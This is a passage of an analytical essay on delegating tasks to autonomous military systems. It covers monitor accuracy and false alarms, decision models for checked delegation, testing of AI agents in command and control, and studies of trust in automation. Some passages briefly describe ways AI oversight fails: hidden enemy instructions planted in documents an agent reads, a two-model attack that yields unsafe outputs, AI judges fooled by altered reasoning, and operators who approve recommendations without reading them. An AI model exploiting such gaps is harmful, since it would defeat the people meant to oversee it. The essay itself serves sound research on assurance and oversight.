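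Hidden connections of this kind are common in engineering. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, warns that redundant components may share software, communications, calibration or a power supply. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists conditions that make radar recognition difficult, including changes in a vehicle's pose, moving parts, partial cover, jamming and types of target missing from the training data. For example, a launcher with its tubes raised can look different on radar from the same launcher on the road.

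When camera and radar disagree, the pilot knows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. Showing her the disagreement can still help. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that perception software should accompany each label with the supporting evidence, an uncertainty estimate, the place and time for which the answer holds, and the conditions in which it is reliable. If those conditions are not met, the output should be "unknown". A message such as "launcher, camera only, seen 40 seconds ago, nothing on radar" would give the pilot a better idea of what to check than a score of 0.9.

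### The system's forecast of its own success

A search can fail even if the software recognises every object correctly, for example if the aircraft runs low on fuel halfway along the valley. Some researchers have therefore tried to make a machine forecast whether it will complete its task. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of ways to help people judge autonomous systems, describes an early proposal called machine self-confidence. Its scale runs from −1 (no confidence in achieving the mission's goals) to 1 (complete confidence), with 0 meaning total uncertainty.

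A robot can forecast its performance on a task by simulating it many times. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot ran 100 simulations of each navigation task and compared the results with a minimum the user had set. The interface then showed one of five grades, from "very bad" to "very good".

A forecast made before take-off can become outdated. The method in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) compares the robot's predicted state with its actual state and calculates a new forecast when the difference is surprising. If the aircraft should have reached the third ridge after six minutes but headwinds have kept it at the second, the new forecast might fall from "good" to "bad" while the pilot still has time to send another aircraft. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment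 to aid in autonomy adjustment*, proposed using such self-assessments to match a robot's level of autonomy to its competence, so that it gets more freedom where it can do the task well.

These forecasts depend on the machine's model of the world. If the model contains no decoys, all 100 simulated searches may succeed. The real aircraft will then reach each ridge on time and report a decoy as a launcher, and nothing will count as a surprise because the flight will have matched the forecast.

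Researchers have built monitors for robot arms that look for signs that the task is failing. *ActProbe* (2026) compares each planned sequence of movements with the previous one and measures how large the movements are. It raised alerts before a failure became visible. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combined a similar consistency check with an AI model that answers questions about video. On a box-closing task, the combination caught every failure, with a false-alarm rate of 13%.

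Results on a real robot were more mixed. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the best monitor for a stove task caught 8 of 11 failures and gave one false alarm in eight successful attempts. It typically warned two seconds before the human operator stopped the robot. An automatic brake could act in that time, but a pilot looking at something else probably could not. On a task with cups, the best monitor caught 8 of 14 failures, including all six at the second cup. It missed all four at the first cup because those attempts ended before reaching any state the monitor had learned.

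Even good test scores can mislead. Failed attempts tend to last longer, because a failing robot may keep trying until its time runs out. A monitor that simply becomes more likely to raise an alarm as time passes could therefore appear to detect failure, while giving the operator no more information than a clock. *EgoOddball* (2026) proposes comparing monitors over the same observation window to remove this advantage. In the box-closing study, when the AI model received a single image instead of a video, it raised false alarms on the grounds that 30 of the 30 seconds had elapsed.

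### Live video and battle damage assessment

The pilot can also check by watching live video from the search aircraft. She might recognise at once that the "launcher" is a timber lorry, because she knows things about lorries and forests that were not in the training images. Her judgement is also largely independent of the software's, so it is a valuable second opinion.

But she can see only what the camera shows, so she won't see a launcher that is under netting or outside the frame. The video may also arrive late. At 50 m/s, a two-second delay means the aircraft is 100 metres past the place shown on her screen. This hardly matters in a search, but if a weapon is five seconds from impact, the delay uses up a good part of the time she has to intervene. Hills or jamming may also cut the link, as has happened to many drones in combat.

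Watching video also takes the pilot's attention. If she watches all of an eight-minute search, she loses most of the time she hoped to save by delegating it. The aircraft could instead send still pictures of the objects it classed as launchers. Fifteen pictures at ten seconds each would take two and a half minutes to check. She could reject objects wrongly classed as launchers, but the pictures would not include any launcher that the software had overlooked or classed as a lorry.

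After a strike, another aircraft can photograph the target for battle damage assessment. This checks the result directly, which none of the other methods do. A burnt-out vehicle is good evidence of a hit, and a large second explosion suggests the vehicle was carrying ammunition. But smoke may hide the target, and a launcher with wrecked electronics may look undamaged from above. A burnt decoy may also be hard to tell from a burnt launcher. The second aircraft also has to reach the area and survive there.

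An assessment made after one strike may be in time to stop the next. Suppose an autonomous aircraft is to attack four vehicles at ten-minute intervals. If a photograph taken five minutes after the first attack shows a destroyed ambulance, the commander can cancel the remaining three attacks.

Assessments also record how often the system chooses the right target, but this record grows slowly. After 20 correct strikes in a row, analysts can state with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 14% (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The record also leaves out every launcher that the system failed to find.

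### Alarms and the operator's time

Suppose the search aircraft classifies 1,000 objects during a two-hour mission and gets 20 wrong. Its monitor catches 18 of the errors (90%) and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 correct classifications (5%). The pilot gets 67 alarms, of which only 18 (27%) are real, and two errors pass without an alarm.

A monitor that is right about 90% of errors and 95% of correct answers sounds better than this. Most of its alarms are false because there are so many more correct answers to flag by mistake. If p is the software's error rate, c the share of errors that the monitor catches and f the share of correct answers that it flags, then

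share of alarms that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

The table changes one number at a time.

| Case | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2 |
| The software makes 2 errors per 1,000 instead of 20 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3% | 0.2 |
| The monitor flags 1% of correct answers instead of 5% | 18 | 9.8 | 65% | 2 |
| The monitor catches 60% of errors instead of 90% | 12 | 49 | 20% | 8 |

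In the second row, the recognition software is ten times better, but the pilot gets nearly as many alarms, and almost all of them are now false. Designers who improve the software therefore need to improve the monitor as well, mainly by reducing f. Raising the alarm threshold reduces f, but the monitor then usually catches fewer errors.

If each alarm takes 30 seconds to check, 67 alarms take about 34 minutes, more than a quarter of the mission. An alarm interrupts the pilot every 107 seconds on average, and she spends nearly 25 of those minutes on false alarms. In return, the unflagged answers are much more reliable. Two of the 933 are wrong, or about one in 467, compared with one in 50 before.

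The monitor's value depends on what the pilot would have done without it. It makes delegation possible for a pilot who won't trust unchecked answers, because checking all 1,000 objects by eye would take more than eight hours. But if she would have accepted every answer, the monitor adds half an hour of work.

It also depends on her patience. After an hour in which about three alarms in four were false, she may start dismissing them at a glance. If she properly checks only one alarm in three, she will catch about six errors and miss 14. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes two ways in which operators might react to advice that they repeatedly can't understand in time. They may ignore the machine altogether, or they may accept its advice without understanding it. The analysis used an invented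 air traffic control system and no data from operators, so it doesn't show how common these risks are.

### Planning and command software built from AI agents

A label such as "launcher" is either right or wrong, but it is harder to say what would make a campaign plan correct. Armed forces are starting to use AI for planning too. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. An agent here is an AI model with a memory, tools such as databases and sensors, and software that lets it carry out many steps toward a goal.

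In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked how much confidence existing tests can justify in such systems. They screened 26 documents, mostly from US, British and NATO bodies, extracted 240 testing practices and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test, arrived at eight assumptions, and argued that all eight hold less well for agents. Most of the examples below come from their imagined scenarios.

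| What established testing assumes | How an agent can undermine it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that screens the main attack both count as "reassignments", but the second could be disastrous |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sensors and documents to consult, and a document may contain hidden instructions from an enemy |
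| The set of connected systems is fixed | An ally's system joins during the operation, with its own rules of engagement |
| Repeated trials sample the same stable process | Two staffs give the agent the same problem and receive different plans |
| Test results stay valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory changes its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | The agent reorders priorities, and nobody can tell whether it has responded to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent |
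| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Separate agents for supply, strikes and reconnaissance each produce a sound plan, but the plans assume different timetables |
| A human operator can control the system | The operator lacks an accurate picture of the system, or the awareness, authority or time to intervene |

The memory example matters most for live checks. An agent that maintains a picture of nearby ships may carry both the original sightings and its own inferences from one watch to the next. If the display doesn't separate them, the relieving officer can't tell whether a submarine symbol represents a sonar contact or a guess from six hours ago, and the two could easily deserve different amounts of trust.

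Combining agents can also remove protections that each one has alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two AI models together, compared with less than 3% of the time when attacking either model on its own.

The review finds no support in the public record for broad claims about agents, such as "this planning system is reliable", but it identifies narrower claims that testers could support once testing methods mature.

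First, testers might show that the agent works within a stated role and set of conditions. For example, they might show that it can suggest supply routes for one brigade, using named databases, without claiming anything about its ability to plan an attack. Makers of self-driving cars already define operating conditions this way, but weather and road types are easier to list than an enemy's actions.

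Testers could also examine each step the agent took to reach an answer. A supply plan may look fine even though the agent used an old fuel report or skipped a required check. Reviewing every step by hand takes a lot of work, so developers often have another AI model judge the steps, but that model can be fooled. In one study that the review cites, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore consider AI judges better suited to exploration than to certification.

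Some rules are precise enough for software to enforce during the mission, much as run time assurance enforces a geofence. A checker could block any order to move a unit across a boundary until a named officer approves it. The checker could not enforce the instruction "support the main effort", because nobody has defined that goal precisely enough to check.

Finally, testers can run the agent many times on the same task with the same starting memory and record how much its results vary. An operator needs this baseline to recognise a real change in behaviour. Small improvements may also fall within this variation. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

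These conclusions come from comparing testing methods with the properties of agents. The review included no trials of a command system, and classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems.

### When approval becomes routine

In one scenario in the review, an agent tracks the status of military units and continually recommends new assignments, each of which an officer must approve. The agent determines how many recommendations the officer has to consider, regardless of the size of the staff. With 200 recommendations in an eight-hour watch, the officer has 144 seconds for each. If heavy fighting raises the number to 800, the officer has 36 seconds for each, at a time when mistakes are likely to do the most harm.

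Approval rates can rise because the system has become more reliable or because officers have stopped reading its recommendations, and a rate of 99% is consistent with either. If officers approve almost everything without examining it, they have in effect delegated the decisions, even though they still formally make each one. Richard and colleagues recommend measuring how often officers reject a recommendation and recording why. The organisers of an exercise could also include some recommendations they know to be bad and count how many are approved.

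The review did not assess supervisability, the assumption that a human operator can control the system. Richard and colleagues explain that this would require studying human operators, which lay outside the practices they had collected, and measuring the system's baseline behaviour to judge an operator's reliance against it. They call this the largest remaining gap and write that, until someone fills it, the promise of human oversight "rests on the presence of an operator" and not on evidence that the operator exercises oversight.

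### Monitors that fail and evidence that expires

Monitors can also fail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists failures such as incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, interruptions in service and too many alerts. Some of these are hard to notice, because a monitor that has stopped receiving data may look the same as one that has found nothing wrong. The survey recommends that designers specify, for each monitored condition, which signal is used, how often it updates, what triggers a response, how soon the response must come and who is responsible for it. It also recommends watching for trends. If a safety filter intervened twice an hour last month and now intervenes ten times an hour, safety margins may be shrinking even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

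The evidence that a system is reliable can also go out of date. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls this "evidence decay". An agent's memory may fill with old assumptions, or the meaning of a field in a database it uses may change. The agent may then no longer be reliable, even though it has not failed any of its original tests.

*R-BED* (2026) proposes a register of test evidence. Each entry records what the evidence supports, the exact configuration and conditions of the test, a review date, an optional expiry date and the events that would make the evidence invalid sooner. When something changes, an entry may need no action, a person's review or a new test, depending on what its evidence relied on. If engineers gave the search aircraft a new camera, they would have to retest how well it recognises launchers, but the evidence that it stays inside the border could remain valid.

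The monitor's own performance figures belong in such a register, because the 90% and 5% in the alarm calculation would come from tests over particular terrain. If the monitor caught only 60% of errors over a snowy forest, the number of undetected errors would rise from two to eight, but this would look like a slight improvement to the pilot because she would get 61 alarms instead of 67. She could test the recognition software by flying it past friendly vehicles whose types she knew, but this would reveal little about the monitor because, at an error rate of 2%, she would need about 500 known vehicles to produce ten errors for it to catch.

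## A model of when an operator should hand over control

A pilot deciding whether to hand over a search has to consider how good the monitor is, how well she could search by hand, and how much harm a failed search would do. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, put considerations like these on a single scale to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. Their method needs the chance of a failure, the rates at which the person and the machine each miss failures or raise false alarms, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. We can use similar inputs to work out when an operator should delegate a whole task.

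### The value of each choice

The following model uses made-up numbers for illustration. It measures everything in points, and a mission with no gains or losses scores zero.

The autonomous search succeeds with probability p and is then worth B. If it fails, it costs L. If the pilot searches by hand, the result is worth M on average, after allowing for her own mistakes and for the attention she takes away from her flying. Delegating without a check is worth

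pB − (1 − p)L.

A check catches a share s of the failures early enough to cut their cost from L to k. It also wrongly stops a share f of the searches that would have succeeded, which are then worth nothing, and it costs c to run. Delegating with a check is worth

p(1 − f)B − (1 − p)[sk + (1 − s)L] − c.

Suppose p = 0.95, B = 10, L = 100 and M = 6. Unchecked delegation is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. This is less than 6, so the pilot should search by hand, even though the software succeeds 19 times in 20.

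With a check added (s = 0.8, k = 5, f = 0.05 and c = 0.5), successful searches contribute 0.95 × 0.95 × 10 = 9.025 points. Failures subtract 0.05 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100) = 1.2 points and the check subtracts 0.5, which leaves about 7.3. The pilot should now delegate, although the aircraft is no better at searching than before.

If the check catches only 30% of failures in time, delegation is worth about 4.95, so she should keep control. The break-even value of s is about 0.52.

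Only failures caught within the intervention window count toward s. A monitor that detects every failure but sounds half of its alarms too late has an s of 0.5, just below the break-even point. If all its alarms are late, it prevents no failures, and delegation is worth only 3.5 to the pilot. That is one point less than with no monitor, because false stops and running the monitor still reduce the value of delegation.

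The model scores a false stop at zero, which favours checked delegation, because false stops can do harm. *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA report by Wiener and Curry (1980), describes an airliner whose stall warning went off falsely at about 150 knots during take-off from Denver. The crew aborted the take-off and ran off the end of the runway, which badly damaged the aircraft and injured some passengers. If false stops scored about −28 points on average, checked delegation would be worth no more than searching by hand.

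The value of f also covers the whole mission. If a monitor checks the aircraft once a second during an eight-minute search, it makes 480 checks. To stop only 5% of good searches, it must raise a false alarm on no more than about one check in 9,400, assuming the false alarms are independent.

### When a check changes the decision

The table keeps the check at s = 0.8 and varies how often the search software fails. Searching by hand is still worth 6.

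| Failure rate | Delegate without a check | Delegate with a check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.0 | 5.7 | Search by hand |
| 5% | 4.5 | 7.3 | Delegate with a check |
| 3% | 6.7 | 8.0 | Delegate with a check |
| 1% | 8.9 | 8.7 | Delegate without a check |

Whether or not she has the check, the pilot should search by hand if the failure rate is above about 9.0% and delegate if it is below 3.6%. Between these rates, she should delegate only if she has the check. Below 1.3%, she is better off delegating without the check.

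*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar thresholds in a more general model. Small changes in the ability of the worker or the AI can cause abrupt jumps between no delegation, delegation with verification and delegation without it. The paper attributes these jumps to the structure of the choice rather than to a particular formula. In the pilot example, reducing the failure rate from 5% to 4% would not change the behaviour of pilots who have no check, but reducing it from 4% to 3% should make all of them delegate, if they share the same values of B, L and M.

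A pilot and a commander may value the same outcome differently. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* gives the worker and the institution separate scales of value, which seems right for armed forces too. A commander who counts a failed search as a loss of 50 points would want the pilot to delegate without a check, since this would be worth 7.0 points. A pilot who expects to be the one flying past the missed launcher may count the loss as 100 points and search by hand, and both would have calculated correctly.

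### When jamming makes manual control worse

Suppose the pilot has only the weak check, with s = 0.3, because most of the failures it detects show up too late on her video. Delegation is worth 4.95 and searching by hand is worth 6, so she searches by hand. An enemy then jams the radio link. She can barely steer the aircraft, which reduces M to 2, and she loses the video she needs for the check. Unchecked delegation is worth 4.5 if the aircraft can search without the link, so she should now hand over the search.

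Delegation has risen while verification has fallen, which also matters for drone crews who face jamming in combat. High use of an autonomous function is therefore weak evidence that operators can check it, because they may have no good alternative.

This result assumes that the jamming doesn't affect the software's performance. When M is 2, unchecked delegation is the better choice only if the failure rate is below about 7.3%. If the enemy also disrupts satellite navigation and the failure rate rises to 10%, delegation is worth −1, which is worse than cancelling the search.

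### Learning from known outcomes

So far the pilot has known p, but in practice she has to estimate it. The arithmetic behind the 300 trial flights works for any number of independent uses. After n uses without a failure, the highest failure rate q that remains plausible at 95% confidence solves (1 − q)^n = 0.05, so

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact version of this calculation for small medical trials. Sixty verified uses without a failure support an upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate, compared with 1% for the 300 flights.

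If a cautious pilot acts on this upper bound, she would need about 32 clean searches before delegating with the good check, about 81 before delegating without one, and nearly 230 before she could justify switching the check off. So a live check lets her start delegating much sooner, and it can help her build the record that eventually makes the check unnecessary.

Only uses whose outcome she learns count toward that record. If the aircraft searches 60 valleys without any reported problem but ground patrols later examine only 20 of them, the upper bound is about 15%, rather than the 5% it would be if they had examined all 60. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly warns that a finding of no harm from a drug means little until one knows how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

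An imperfect check gives only partial evidence of a system's reliability. Sixty uses without an alarm support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 6% if the check catches 80% of failures, and about 17% if it catches 30%. Both figures assume that the uses are independent, which would not be true of sixty searches of one valley in the same dry week. Reliability can also drop without any signal, and Tan and colleagues point out that operators must then infer the change from a few scattered errors.

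People who distrust an automated system are unlikely to use it, and without using it they get little information that could change their minds. Lee and See (2004) describe this feedback loop in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on why people use or reject automated systems. Because of the loop, small differences in initial trust can lead one operator to full automation and another to full manual control.

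Suppose the pilot believes that the software fails on 10% of searches, when the true rate is 1%. She searches by hand, which is worth 6 points, and never discovers that delegating without the check is worth 8.9. Even if her estimate were right, a trial with the check would be worth only about 0.35 points less than searching by hand, so she could test her belief over a few dozen trials and lose few points.

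Lee and See note that some automation is easier to observe than this. The pilot can let recognition software label objects while she searches by hand, then compare its labels with her own. But she can't judge how well the aircraft steers itself until she hands over the steering.

### Trust as a substitute for monitoring

In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions in the expectation that the party will do something important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". Lee and See write that this is the most widely used definition, and that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical.

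This creates a problem for the claim that operators hold back because they lack live checks. If trust can replace monitoring, a pilot with good grounds for trust doesn't need to monitor. The model gives the same result if trust means her estimate of p. The good check adds 6.7 points to the value of delegation at a failure rate of 10% and 2.8 points at 5%, but subtracts 0.2 at 1%. So test results, training or a long record could have the same effect on her decision as an instrument in the cockpit.

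Lee and See argue that appropriate reliance requires trust to have both the right average level and good *resolution*, meaning that it changes substantially when the system's capability does. If the software finds 95% of launchers in desert and 60% in forest, a pilot who rates her trust at 6 out of 7 in desert and 5.5 in forest has poor resolution. *Functional specificity* means trusting each part according to its own ability, such as the navigation but not the camera. *Temporal specificity* means that trust follows changes as they happen. A live check should help most with temporal specificity, because the pilot can't learn from past missions that fog has just reached the valley.

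Even well-founded trust may not lead to delegation. Lee and See say delegation also depends on workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the automation and the operator's confidence in her own ability. A pilot who overestimates her own search as worth 8 points will reject even the checked search, which is worth 7.3. A better monitor on the aircraft would do little to correct her overestimate, but feedback on the launchers she has missed might.

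Lee and See also doubt that people decide by calculation. They consider expected-value approaches useful for working out how much trust is warranted, but argue that experts seldom compare every option consciously and that emotion strongly affects trust. The research they review suggests that a system's worst behaviour affects trust disproportionately. One failure in 60 searches raises the statistical upper bound on the failure rate from 5% to just under 8%. That is still low enough to justify delegating with the good check, but a real pilot might never use the software again.

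How predictable a fault is seems to matter as much as its size. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant error, and that people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault in advance. The second finding fits the model because a pilot who knows that the software fails near bridges can take over there, which makes s close to 1 for that kind of failure.

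In a later paper, *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee (a different Lee) argue that information about the machine is not enough to make people and AI systems work well together in the long run. They add "responsivity", the ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. A responsive search aircraft might hold back a routine message while the pilot is evading a missile. The idea is plausible, but Chiou and Lee were still developing a measure of responsivity and had not yet tested it on people.

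### Tate's case against talking about trust

*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon, argues that the word "trust" covers several different needs. Tate therefore finds it unhelpful when defence officials and companies call for engineers to "build in" trust, as they often do. A commander needs what Tate calls assurance, which is enough justified confidence to authorize a system's use in specified circumstances. An operator needs to rely on the system appropriately, which depends on the interface, training and familiarity as well as on test results. Congress wants to know whether the system justifies its funding.

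Engineers also can't build trust into a system, because trust depends partly on people they don't control. Tate instead proposes assurance cases, which are explicit arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use. For the search aircraft, the commander's case might rest on 300 trial flights over similar terrain. The pilot may need to know something narrower, such as whether the camera software will work in tonight's fog.

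Under Tate's definition, a trustworthy system must dependably do its job and avoid doing harm, and the people meant to work with it must dependably use it correctly. So s depends on both the monitor and the pilot. If a monitor detects 90% of failures in time but the pilot acts on only half of its warnings, s is 0.45 and she would do better to search by hand.

His objection to trust as a design goal is convincing, and his distinction between commander and operator matches the one between permission and willingness. But he still accepts that operators' subjective trust affects how well they work with a machine, and that a machine they ignore or turn off is useless.

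Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, keep the word "trust", although they count more than a hundred academic definitions of trust in technology. Much of this disagreement is about vocabulary, because they advise military testers to calibrate trust rather than maximise it, which is close to what Tate means by appropriate reliance.

### Operators who stop watching

A check that relies on a person may get weaker as the system gets better. After watching 50 good searches in a row, the pilot may hardly look at the fifty-first. If she misses more than about a third of the warnings she could have acted on, s falls from 0.8 to below 0.52, and she should have kept control. An automatic monitor with its own fallback avoids this problem.

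Wiener and Curry suggested that machines of intermediate reliability could be especially dangerous. Operators of a very unreliable machine expect malfunctions and get practice in handling them, while operators of a very reliable one rarely have to intervene. A machine of intermediate reliability may seem reliable enough to ignore and still fail often enough to cause accidents. They offered this as a plausible idea for research and had no experiment to support it.

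Razin and Alexander describe how US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The operators had the time and ability to examine the radar tracks and stop the engagements. Razin and Alexander say they failed to do so because their training had taught them to trust the system, although many other factors contributed. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) call such over-reliance automation bias. It can persist even when other information contradicts the machine.

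However, operators are sometimes right to watch a system less. Lee and See discuss the idea that operators may balance the effort of monitoring against the probability of a failure. In the illustration, the pilot should stop checking once the failure rate falls below 1.3%. If a failure made the pilot lose 1,000 points instead of 100, as it might if a weapon could hit a friendly aircraft, the threshold would fall to about 0.13%. Few operators will see enough outcomes to know that a system is that reliable.

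Other models differ on whether reliability should matter here. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004) calculated how often operators in a flight simulation should look at each task. In that model, the best pattern of looking did not depend on how reliable the automation was, so operators who looked less often at a system because it was reliable would be making a mistake. Experiments have since tested how operators respond to information about reliability.

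Inattention may also make a caught failure more harmful. The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation improves routine performance but does more harm when the automation fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea against critics who doubt that it applies to complex real-world work. If the pilot needs a minute to work out where the aircraft is before she can take over, k will be higher than 5. Delegating with the good check would still be worthwhile until k reached about 38.

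### Checks that take too much attention

The pilot delegates partly to free her attention, but checking the system can use it up again. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them, for instance when the operator is still responsible for abnormal conditions. Wiener and Curry write that monitoring usually comes second to tasks that demand an immediate response. A pilot avoiding another aircraft will not be watching the search.

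Suppose that watching the whole search on video takes attention worth 3 points. Even if she caught every failure in time, delegation would be worth only about 5.8, so she might as well search by hand. A quick look that caught 60% of failures and took attention worth 0.3 points would make delegation worth about 6.6. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* assumes that early checks find the obvious errors, and that deeper checks, such as consulting an expert, take progressively more effort. If this holds for military systems, designers should look for quick checks that catch the most damaging failures before they try to show the operator everything.

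### Checks that create false confidence

A status display could also lead the pilot to delegate when she shouldn't. If she believes that a check catches 80% of failures in time but it actually catches 30%, she expects 7.3 points per mission from delegating and gets 4.95, about one point less than she would get by searching by hand. She delegates as readily as she would if the check did catch 80%, so a rise in delegation alone isn't enough to show that a check works.

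Razin and Alexander cite research suggesting that appearing transparent can increase users' trust in a system, even if it reveals nothing useful. Wiener and Curry raised a related concern about alarms. They asked whether operators might rely too much on warning systems whose logic was too complex for them to check, and when operators might start treating a warning system as their main safeguard instead of a backup.

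Adding a monitor could then reduce the share of failures caught. Suppose the pilot's own glances at the video catch 50% of failures in time, and engineers add a monitor that catches 40%. If the two are independent and she keeps looking, together they catch 70%. If she stops looking and relies on the monitor, it catches 40%, which is less than she caught without it.

She would have trouble learning this from ordinary missions. At a failure rate of 5%, she can expect only five failures in 100 searches, and she may never hear about the ones that go uncaught. Instructors could help her learn it faster by inserting known faults into practice missions and then showing her which ones went uncaught.

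## Experiments on reliability information and the use of automation

The expected-value model describes what a pilot should do with her knowledge of a system. Experimenters study what people actually do by changing the machine, or what people know about it. They then usually record how much people say they trust the machine, whether they follow its advice, or whether they hand it a task.

Some researchers use "delegation" to mean more than handing over a task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses it for the choice between relying on an AI's output and acting independently. By that definition, a pilot delegates when she accepts the system's label "launcher", even if she steered the camera along the valley herself. An experiment on whether she accepts such labels may show how she treats advice, but it can't show whether she would have the system search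 the valley unsupervised.

### Telling people how reliable an aid is

Much of the early research was about friendly fire. Engineers had designed devices that let a soldier send a microwave or laser signal to a possible target, and friendly forces' equipment would reply. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) asked whether people would rely on an automated aid too much (misuse) or too little (disuse). Ninety-one college students looked at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and judged whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. They worked either alone or with an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time.

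Misuse was about twice as common as disuse (rates of 0.27 and 0.13), and it was more common regardless of the aid's reliability. If soldiers behaved like these students, armed forces would have a problem with relying on automation too much, the opposite of the problem the Defense Science Board described. But a student who accepts a wrong hint about a slide risks very little. The aid also only gave advice, so the students could not hand the search over to it.

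A Canadian defence project later studied a rifle-mounted version of such a device in three experiments, which Bryant (2009) describes in the project's closing report, *Combat Identification (15au)*. The device sends out a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed. The soldier's readiness to shoot should therefore depend on how often targets that do not reply are enemies.

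In the first experiment, by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), participants decided whether to shoot with help from a simulated version of the aid. The team measured reliance with signal detection theory, which separates two aspects of a person's choices. Sensitivity is the ability to tell enemies from friends, and response bias is the general readiness to shoot. Both come from the hit rate H (the share of enemies the person shoots at) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of friends). One standard measure of response bias is β, where

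ln β = [z(F)² − z(H)²] / 2

and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A lower β means a greater readiness to shoot.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best β is the ratio of friends to enemies among the targets. If 80% of the targets that give no reply are enemies, the best β for those targets is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With a less reliable aid, for which only 60% of them are enemies, it is 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67. A soldier who shoots at 90% of the enemies and 20% of the friends in this group has a β of about 0.63. That is nearly ideal with the less reliable aid but too cautious with the better one, so a soldier who behaves this way with both is relying too little on the better aid. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, both ideal values are four times as high.

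This method gave the team a standard for judging whether reliance was appropriate, which a count of accepted advice would not have done. Participants had trouble estimating how reliable the aid was. When the experimenters told them its true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. Bryant reports the direction of this effect but not its size.

The result is good evidence that knowing a system's reliability can change what people do with it. However, the participants learned this from a general statement about the aid, so the experiment supports test results and briefings at least as much as live checks. In the model's terms, the statement helped people estimate p but gave them no way to catch a particular failure.

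In the same experiment, participants who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. But belief in its reliability was not highly correlated with reliance. Bryant suggests that belief affects reliance through trust. This may be right, but correlations alone can't establish the order of cause and effect.

In the second experiment, the team changed how soldiers activated the aid and how it presented its answer. These changes affected reported trust but generally not reliance. A manufacturer who measured only trust would have overestimated how much the device's design affected soldiers' decisions.

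### Showing reliability case by case

Reliability information that changes from case to case lets an operator treat answers differently, whereas a fixed statement such as "this software is right 80% of the time" applies equally to every answer. Suppose the pilot's software classifies 100 objects, half in clear air and half in fog. It correctly classifies 95% of the objects in clear air and 65% of those in fog, an average of 80%. If she knows only the average, she can accept every answer, which leaves 20 errors, or check all 100 objects. If the display shows the figure for each object, she can check only the 50 in fog and catch 17 or 18 of the errors.

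The third Canadian experiment, which Neyedli and colleagues published in 2011, compared ways of displaying reliability. One format used a graphical element that faded and broke up as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a proportion. Each could appear with the aid's identification of the target or separately from it. Bryant reports that the fading element improved participants' sensitivity, and that showing reliability together with identity led participants to rely on the aid more appropriately.

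The advantage of combining them makes sense when someone has only a second or two to decide, because checking a separate gauge takes another glance. A display like this could also track changes in reliability during a patrol, for instance when allied troops without transponders enter the area. But the experiment compared formats only with each other, so it shows how to present reliability information better but doesn't measure how much people gain from having it.

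Civilian research suggests that displaying a confidence level can raise or lower trust. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), people acting as pedestrians trusted an autonomous vehicle more when it displayed high confidence. In interviews, 12 said they would trust a vehicle more if it communicated its uncertainty, and eight said they would trust it less. One participant found the text message reassuring but said a figure like 20% made them question what the vehicle was doing. That could be a reasonable reaction if the vehicle really was that uncertain. But a pedestrian only decides whether to cross and has no task to hand over to the vehicle.

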